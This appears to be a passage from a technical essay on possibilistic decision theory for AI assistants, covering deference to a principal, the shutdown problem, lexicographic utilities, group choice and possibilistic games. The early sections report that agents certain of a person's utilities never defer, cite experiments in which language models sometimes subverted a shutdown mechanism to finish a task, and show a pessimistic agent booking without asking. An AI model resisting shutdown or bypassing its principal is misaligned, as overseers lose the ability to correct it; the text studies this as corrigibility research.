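Real people make errors, so an agent that is certain of their utilities would never defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not build assistants on models that give only a single best estimate of a person's utility. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, an agent with such a model never deferred. If messages carry a penalty, an agent without uncertainty does not defer even to a person who makes no errors, and an uncertain agent defers only if the expected benefit is at least as large as the penalty.

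Benavoli and colleagues' second claim concerns incomplete preferences. Suppose the principal judges options by two conflicting utilities and has no fixed way to trade one off against the other. If the agent forces her to pick, she may weigh the two differently each time and contradict herself. They prove that, under one model of this behaviour, her answers look like those of a person who makes random errors, and an agent without uncertainty would then evade her supervision. They note that developers of language models usually collect preferences through such forced choices. If the principal may instead answer that two options are incomparable, and she makes no errors, no alternative dominates deferring.

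This supports collecting better data but doesn't show that incompleteness is necessary. The earlier result shows that an uncertain agent may still defer to someone who appears to make errors. "Not dominated" is also weaker than "optimal". When the utilities conflict, the agent may be unable to rank deferring against acting, and the theorem doesn't determine what it should do.

The third claim concerns the shutdown problem, which Thornley (2024) sets out in *The shutdown problem*. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when this hinders their other goals. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in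 which several language models, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

In their model, the agent's utility is the sum of a part for the shutdown button and a part for the task. They show that the agent can respect both "shut down" and "stay on" only if the value of shutting down depends on which instruction the principal gave. Obeying must also be worth more than anything the agent could gain on its tasks. A fixed bonus for obeying is not enough, because six tasks worth up to 1 each can outweigh a bonus of 5.

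The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, in which the agent compares options by obedience first and by the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of task gains can equal the value of one act of obedience. Unlike lexicographic refinement, this method puts one kind of value ahead of another.

Strict priorities work badly when the agent can't be sure of respecting them. Benavoli and colleagues observe that a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a shutdown instruction clear enough to avoid this problem. The pessimistic rule penalizes driving less severely, because a fatal accident with plausibility 0.2 cannot lower an option's score below 0.8. For the same reason, the rule would not protect an off switch absolutely.

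Benavoli and colleagues mainly assume utilitarianism, expected utility maximisation and Bayesian reasoning, though they do not fully endorse utilitarianism. The "uncertainty" in their title is therefore a probability distribution, and their theorems do not cover an agent with only a plausibility ranking. They also assume that the agent shares the principal's aims, and they accept that their guarantees fail if the two hold different beliefs about the world. How to build a lexicographic utility into a working system remains open.

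### Deferring under the pessimistic rule

Neither Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nor Benavoli and colleagues consider the pessimistic rule, so its implications for deferring are inferred from its formula, not taken from a published result.

If the principal makes no errors, deferring gives her the better of the two options under every hypothesis, so it scores at least as high as either one. The table shows the scores when the agent proposes A and a different option is the fallback.

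| If the agent does nothing | Score of booking A | Score of doing nothing | Score of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The agent has a definite reason to defer only in the last row. Let s be the higher of the two options' scores. In general, deferring has a score above s exactly when, under every hypothesis with plausibility of at least 1 − s, at least one of the two options has a satisfaction level above s. This is much more demanding than the condition for an expected-utility agent, which gains from deferring whenever each option might be the better one.

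More uncertainty doesn't give the pessimistic agent a reason to consult the principal. If all three hypotheses are fully plausible and C is the alternative, booking A scores 0, while deferring and doing nothing both score 0.4. The agent is then unwilling to act on its own, which is safe, but it is indifferent between deferring and doing nothing.

The middle row is more worrying because booking A without permission ties with deferring. The plain rule therefore allows the agent to bypass the principal, and whether she has a say depends on how the tie is broken. Here too, a refinement that satisfies Pareto efficiency solves the problem, since it ranks deferring above both alternatives whenever each of the two options is better under some possible hypothesis.

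The principal's errors weaken this conclusion. If a wrong choice has possibility ε under every hypothesis, it can't lower the score of deferring below 1 − ε. With D as the alternative and ε at 0.3, deferring scores 0.7, well above 0.4, and the agent strictly prefers deferring as long as ε is below 0.6. But if the agent considers an error fully plausible, the score of deferring falls to the lower of the two options' scores. Suppose the agent proposes B, with A as the alternative. Booking B then scores 0.6 and deferring only 0.4, so the agent books B without asking. No refinement can change that, because the preference is strict.

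## Several people with different preferences

Suppose Nora is travelling to Brussels with her colleague Omar, and the assistant has to book one journey for both. Their preferences may conflict even if the assistant knows them perfectly. Each preference hypothesis h must now be a complete account of what both people prefer, and each option a has a satisfaction level uᵢ(a, h) for each person i under h. The assistant must combine these levels across people as well as across hypotheses.

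### Harsanyi's theorem and the timing effect

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that is often read as a justification of utilitarianism, the view that a group should maximise the sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the group's ranking does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Essghaier (2016), in *Collective Decision Making under Qualitative Possibilistic Uncertainty*, names Peter Diamond among the critics, who wanted a more egalitarian way to combine preferences.

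A sum has a technical advantage over egalitarian rules. The agent can average each person's utility over the hypotheses and then add the averages, or add the utilities under each hypothesis and then average the sums, and it gets the same number either way. If the agent looks at the worst-off person instead, the two orders can give different answers. *Egalitarian Collective Decision Making under Qualitative Possibilistic Uncertainty* (Ben Amor, Essghaier and Fargier, 2015) shows this with two options that can each lead to one of two results. Result 1 has utility 0.3 for Nora and 0.5 for Omar, and result 2 has utility 1 for Nora and 0.4 for Omar.

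| Option | Probability of result 1 | Probability of result 2 | Average utility of whoever is worse off | Lower of the two people's averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

If the agent combines people first, it averages how well the worse-off person does in each result, which favours the second option. If it combines the uncertain cases first, it averages for each person and then takes the lower average, which favours the first option. Roger Myerson called this discrepancy the timing effect. In 1981 he proved that, with probabilities, only a weighted sum avoids it, so any rule that includes a concern for equality produces it.

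### Why the pessimistic rule avoids it

Possibility theory offers an egalitarian rule without a timing effect. The agent uses the pessimistic rule for the hypotheses and the minimum for the people. If it combines hypotheses first, an option's score is

the smallest value, over all people i and then over all hypotheses h, of max(1 − π(h), uᵢ(a, h))

If it combines people first, the score is

the smallest value, over all hypotheses h, of max(1 − π(h), the smallest uᵢ(a, h) over all people i)

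Under each hypothesis h, the floor 1 − π(h) is the same for everybody, so raising only the lowest level to at least the floor gives the same minimum as raising everybody's level to at least the floor. The remaining steps only take minimums, which can be taken in any order. Both formulas therefore give the smallest adjusted level across all people and hypotheses.

The optimistic rule combines a maximum over hypotheses with a minimum over people, and swapping their order can change the result. *Décision collective sous incertitude possibiliste* (Ben Amor, Essghaier and Fargier, 2015) gives an example with two people and two fully plausible cases. Suppose an assistant knows that one of two travellers will love a certain hotel and the other will hate it, but has no idea which. A second hotel is middling for both.

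| Hotel | Levels under h1 (Nora, Omar) | Levels under h2 (Nora, Omar) | Optimistic score, hypotheses first | Optimistic score, people first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we combine scores across hypotheses first, the divisive hotel scores 1 for Nora, because h1 might be true, and 1 for Omar, because h2 might be true. Its overall score is the lower of the two, which is 1. If we combine scores across people first, one of the two people gets 0 under each hypothesis, so the overall score is 0. The two orders rank the hotels in opposite ways.

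Neither order is satisfactory. Putting people first violates unanimity, because the divisive hotel has the higher optimistic score for both travellers and still loses. Putting hypotheses first violates the independence axiom. A result of 1 for Nora and 0 for Omar scores 0, and so does the reverse, so the group is indifferent between the two results. Independence then requires that the group remain indifferent after each is mixed with the second. But mixing the second result with itself scores 0, while mixing the first with the second gives the divisive hotel, which scores 1.

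An optimistic agent can avoid the timing effect by scoring each option by how well the best-off person does, since it then takes only maximums at the last step. Ben Amor and colleagues call this rule aristocratic. An option scores well under it if even one person has a plausible chance of being delighted, whatever happens to the others.

### The ordinal counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem

Ben Amor and colleagues also prove that a cautious group has little choice about how to combine its members' preferences. Their theorem applies the single-person axioms both to each member and to the group.

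| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic members | Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the pessimistic axioms |
| Pessimistic group | The group's ranking satisfies the same axioms |
| Unanimity | If everyone ranks L at least as high as M, so does the group |
| Rich outcomes | For any outcomes x and y, and any subset of the people, some outcome is as good as x for that subset and as good as y for everyone else |
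| Equal complaints | If one person has the worst outcome and all the others have the best, it does not matter to the group who that person is |
| Some power | If a person strictly prefers x to y, and everyone else has the best outcome either way, the group also strictly prefers x |

The first four premises imply that the group ranks options by a weighted minimum, in which some people's complaints may count for less than others'. These premises allow a dictator, since the group would satisfy all four if it adopted Nora's ranking and ignored Omar's. Adding the last two premises removes the weights, so the group must rank each option by how well it serves the worst-off member.

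A case with two people shows where the result comes from. Suppose an outcome gives Nora level 0.8 and Omar level 0.3, written (0.8, 0.3). By the premise of rich outcomes, (0.8, 1) and (1, 0.3) also exist. Now consider a lottery in which both of these are fully possible. A pessimist values such a lottery at its worst outcome, which is 0.8 for Nora and 0.3 for Omar. Each is therefore indifferent between the lottery and (0.8, 0.3), so by unanimity the group is too. But the group is also a pessimist, so it values the lottery at the worse of (0.8, 1) and (1, 0.3). If it considers (1, 0.3) worse, then it must rank (0.8, 0.3) and (1, 0.3) equally, even though Nora is worse off in the first.

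The same method gives a sum when everyone maximises expected utility. Compare a coin toss between (0.8, 0.3) and (1, 1) with a coin toss between (0.8, 1) and (1, 0.3). Nora's average is 0.9 in both and Omar's is 0.65 in both, so the group must be indifferent between them. The group's loss from getting (0.8, 0.3) instead of the ideal (1, 1) therefore equals the loss from Nora's shortfall plus the loss from Omar's.

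The case for protecting the worst-off comes from the premise that the group is pessimistic. Unanimity and rich outcomes only extend the group's attitude to uncertainty to differences between people. Ben Amor and colleagues similarly say that the axioms transfer the additivity of probability to the group in Harsanyi's case and the cautiousness of the pessimistic rule in theirs. When they replace the pessimistic axioms with optimistic ones and keep unanimity, they get the aristocratic rule. So the theorem gives an agent a reason to protect the worst-off only if the agent already accepts uncertainty aversion, and objections to that axiom are also objections to using it here.

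The theorem assumes that the people themselves are pessimists, but Nora and Omar may not be. If the assistant scores options for them by the pessimistic rule, "unanimity" means only that its own scores agree. Both travellers might tell the assistant that they would rather take a chance on the divisive hotel than settle for the middling one. It would still score the divisive hotel 0 and the middling one 0.5 for each of them, and so overrule a wish they share.

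The theorem doesn't tell the agent how to compare Nora's satisfaction with Omar's either. The proof builds a common scale from the group's ranking, which already includes whether a bad result for Nora when Omar is perfectly happy is worse than a bad result for Omar when Nora is perfectly happy. An assistant faces the same problem here as when it compares levels across hypotheses, but it's harder because two people may mean different things by "content".

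Ben Amor and colleagues also assume that everyone has the same knowledge, which they admit is seldom true. The assumption is harmless for an assistant acting for several people, because the assistant has only its own possibility distribution. If the people's own beliefs should count, there is no common distribution to apply to the group, so the assistant has to combine hypotheses first, using each person's beliefs to compute that person's score. In that case, Ben Amor and colleagues no longer regard every timing effect as a paradox.

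### Nine people against one

Suppose an assistant is choosing a restaurant for ten colleagues and knows their tastes. A seafood restaurant gives nine of them level 1 and the tenth 0.2, because she can eat little on the menu. The office canteen gives everybody 0.4. The minimum is 0.2 for the seafood restaurant and 0.4 for the canteen, so the assistant books the canteen to maximize the minimum. If the levels are utilities, the totals are 9.2 and 4, and a utilitarian would book the seafood restaurant.

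An obvious objection to choosing the canteen is that nine people give up a perfect evening so that one person can have a slightly less bad one. The rule would choose the canteen even with 999 seafood lovers and one dissenter. An egalitarian could reply that the totals use distances between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't have. But the objection holds without totals, because nine out of ten people prefer the seafood.

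A better reply is that each person experiences only their own evening, not the total, so the agent should compare complaints one at a time. The strongest complaint at the canteen comes from someone at level 0.4, and the strongest at the seafood restaurant comes from someone at 0.2. The tenth colleague can reasonably ask why she should have the worst evening of anyone in either plan. The answer "because there are nine of us" would justify leaving her out every time.

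How convincing this is depends on what the difference between 0.2 and 0.4 means. The canteen is the decent choice if the tenth colleague would go hungry at level 0.2, but an absurd one if she would only be a little more bored. The minimum is the same in both cases, but the assistant can distinguish them when it draws up the scale. If the difference is trivial, it should put both results on the same level, say 0.4. The two restaurants then tie, and the seafood restaurant wins under a lexicographic refinement, which compares the next-worst person after a tie.

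Uncertainty also weakens the veto. Suppose the most plausible hypothesis is that the tenth colleague likes seafood as much as the others do, and the hypothesis that she doesn't has plausibility 0.5. The rule then raises her level from 0.2 to 0.5, so the seafood restaurant scores 0.5 and beats the canteen. The canteen scores higher only if the second hypothesis has a plausibility above 0.6.

### Importance weights

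The weighted minimum lets an agent limit a person's influence in a similar way. Each person i has a weight wᵢ from 0 to 1, and the agent replaces the level uᵢ with max(1 − wᵢ, uᵢ) before taking the minimum. *Solving Multi-criteria Decision Problems under Possibilistic Uncertainty Using Optimistic and Pessimistic Utilities* (Ben Amor, Essghaier and Fargier) applies the same formula to criteria instead of people and notes that it is a Sugeno integral in which a necessity measure represents the importance of groups of criteria.

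With weights and plausibilities together, an option's score is

the smallest value, over all people i and hypotheses h, of max(1 − min(wᵢ, π(h)), uᵢ(a, h))

The group rule is the ordinary pessimistic rule applied to pairs of a person and a hypothesis, where a pair's plausibility is the smaller of the person's weight and the hypothesis's plausibility. A person with weight 0.5 therefore has the same influence as a person with full weight whose complaint has plausibility 0.5. The group rule also has the faults of the single-person rule. Its score is the smallest number in a larger table, so drowning is more likely, and if it is fully plausible that one person hates every option, all the options tie at 0.

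If the tenth colleague has weight 0.5 and the others have weight 1, the seafood restaurant scores 0.5 even if her dislike of it is certain, and the assistant books it. But the weight raises all her levels below 0.5 to 0.5, so the assistant would be just as willing to book the restaurant if the seafood made her ill and her level were 0. A utilitarian weight shrinks all of a person's gains and losses in proportion. The possibilistic weight leaves her mild complaints at full strength but removes the differences between serious ones, and most people would want the reverse when giving someone less say. This weighting is easier to defend for criteria, or for a company's board, which Ben Amor and colleagues give as an example, than for people with equal claims.

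### Group decision trees

Ben Amor, Essghaier and Fargier (2019), in *Solving sequential collective decision problems under qualitative uncertainty*, extend possibilistic decision trees to multi-step group decisions by giving each leaf a satisfaction level for each person. They then ask which rules let the agent work backwards from the last decisions, as it can for one person.

If the agent combines people first, it replaces the levels at each leaf with a single number. The problem becomes a single-person tree, so working backwards is safe. The pessimistic worst-off rule gives the same scores in either order, so working backwards is also safe under this rule when the agent combines hypotheses first.

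Under the optimistic worst-off rule, an agent that works backwards from the last decision can discard an action that the best plan needs. Suppose one late action gives Nora 0 and Omar 0.4, while another gives both 0.2. Judged at that point, the second is better, because the worst-off person gets 0.2 rather than 0. But suppose this decision arises in only one of two fully plausible developments, and the other gives Nora 0.5 and Omar 0.2. Over the whole plan, Nora can now hope for 0.5 whichever action the agent picks. Omar can hope for 0.4 with the first action and only 0.2 with the second, so the plan with the first action is better.

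The same difficulty arises in groups that mix optimists and pessimists. If Nora is an optimist and Omar a pessimist, the agent has to score the options separately for each of them before combining the scores, because combining people first would impose one attitude on both. The divisive hotel then scores 1 for Nora and 0 for Omar, and the lower score is 0. If the agent respects each person's attitude to risk, it therefore loses the guarantee that the backward method finds a best plan.

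Ben Amor and colleagues tested their methods on 1,000 random trees in each of five sizes, with six people in each group. The table gives average times for the largest trees (1,365 decision nodes) when the agent combines hypotheses first.

| Attitude to uncertainty | Person who determines the score | Exact method | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Worst-off | One backward run | 0.11 |
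| Optimistic | Best-off | One backward run | 0.12 |
| Pessimistic | Best-off | One backward run for each person | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | Worst-off | Branch and bound | 14.2 |
| Mixed | Worst-off | Branch and bound | 16.4 |

Branch and bound builds plans step by step and abandons any that can't beat the best one found so far. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the tree in the worst case, but it took only milliseconds in these tests. For the optimistic worst-off rule, a quick substitute is to work backwards with people first. This found a best plan in 93% of the smallest trees and 85% of the largest. When it failed, its plan had on average at least 93% of the best plan's score, but that percentage means little on an ordinal scale. For the pessimistic best-off rule, the shortcuts found a best plan in at most 39% of the trees, but an exact answer takes little computation under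 that rule.

### Games between people who do not know each other's preferences

So far one agent has chosen for everybody. If Nora and Omar each have their own assistant, neither assistant controls the whole result, and each may be unsure what the other traveller wants. Game theorists call this a game with incomplete information. Harsanyi's standard version, developed in 1967, uses probabilities, and *Possibilistic Games with Incomplete Information* (2019) replaces them with grades of plausibility.

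Each player i has a type θᵢ, which describes the player's private information, including their preferences. Players know their own types but not the others', and all of them start from the same possibility distribution π over combinations of types. A strategy σᵢ tells player i what to do for each type they might have. Given the other players' strategies, an action aᵢ has the score

the smallest value, over all combinations θ₋ᵢ of the others' types, of max(1 − π(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ), uᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), θ))

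where σ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) is what the others do if they have those types and θ is the full combination of types. This is the pessimistic rule again, with the others' types as the hypotheses. The strategies form a pure equilibrium if no player, whatever their type, can raise their own score by changing only their own action. "Pure" means that nobody chooses at random.

Two comparisons that are hard for the assistant are easier or unnecessary for a player. A player knows their own preferences, so comparing their satisfaction across hypotheses about other people is no harder than comparing it across states of the world. Each player considers only their own score, so nobody has to compare one player's satisfaction with another's. The players still need plausibility and satisfaction to be commensurable.

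In the paper's example, a landlord decides whether to accept a tenant, who may be honest or dishonest. An honest tenant prefers to pay the rent and a dishonest one prefers not to. The landlord gets 0.5 if she refuses and 1 if she accepts and the tenant pays. If she accepts and the tenant doesn't pay, she gets 0 if she had been told the tenant was honest and 0.25 if she had been told the tenant was dishonest. After a favourable report, an honest tenant has plausibility 1 and a dishonest one 0.5. If tenants act on their preferences, accepting then scores the smaller of max(0, 1) and max(0.5, 0), which is 0.5, the same as refusing. After an unfavourable report, a dishonest tenant has plausibility 1 and accepting scores 0.25, which is less than refusing.

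Accepting tenants with good reports and refusing those with bad ones is therefore an equilibrium for the landlord. Because of the tie, refusing everybody is also an equilibrium. She would strictly prefer to accept a tenant with a good report if the plausibility of a misleading good report were below 0.5, and would refuse if it were above 0.5.

A possibilistic game doesn't always have a pure equilibrium. When each player has only one possible type, it is an ordinary game, and some ordinary games have no pure equilibrium, for instance when one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. Deciding whether a possibilistic game has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard. The 2019 paper translates the question into a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and reports that this approach is feasible on variants of the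 GAMUT test games.

The earlier *Modelling Incomplete Information in Boolean Games using Possibilistic Logic*, by De Clercq, Schockaert and colleagues, covers games in which the players' goals are logical formulas. An outside observer works out how possible and how certain it is that a given combination of actions is an equilibrium. The 2019 paper argues that this approach suits only games whose details everyone will eventually learn, because the players receive no private information to which they could adapt their actions.

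In ordinary game theory, players can restore an equilibrium by randomising, but that requires probabilities and averages. Hosni and Marchioni (2019), in *Possibilistic randomisation in strategic-form games*, replace the probabilities of actions with possibilities. They characterise a qualitative kind of equilibrium, which scores actions by the Sugeno integral, and a quantitative kind, which uses the Choquet integral. *Solving possibilistic games with incomplete information* (2022) extends mixed equilibria to players who don't know each other's types.

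The size of the game is another obstacle. With ten players who each have two types and two actions, every player's utility table has more than a million entries. *Ordinal Polymatrix Games with Incomplete Information* (Ben Amor, Fargier and colleagues, 2020) shortens the description by splitting the game into games between pairs of neighbours and giving each player the lowest satisfaction they get in any of these. Even if all ten players are neighbours, 1,440 entries in total are enough. If the players' knowledge is coherent, a polynomial-time algorithm can convert such a game into one without uncertainty that has the same pure equilibria.

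In their example, people choose internet providers, and each person is satisfied only if all their neighbours choose the same one. Everyone choosing provider x is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing y. If some people may receive a special offer for x, and it is implausible that only some of them do, there is a third equilibrium in which each person chooses x if they receive the offer and y otherwise. All three satisfy the equilibrium condition, so it can't be used to choose between them. Suppose everyone's satisfaction level is 0.9 when all choose x and 0.6 when all choose y. If each person had a separate assistant, the assistants could get stuck with y, because none of them would gain by switching alone. A single assistant that chose for the whole group, aiming to make its worst-off member as satisfied as possible, would pick x.
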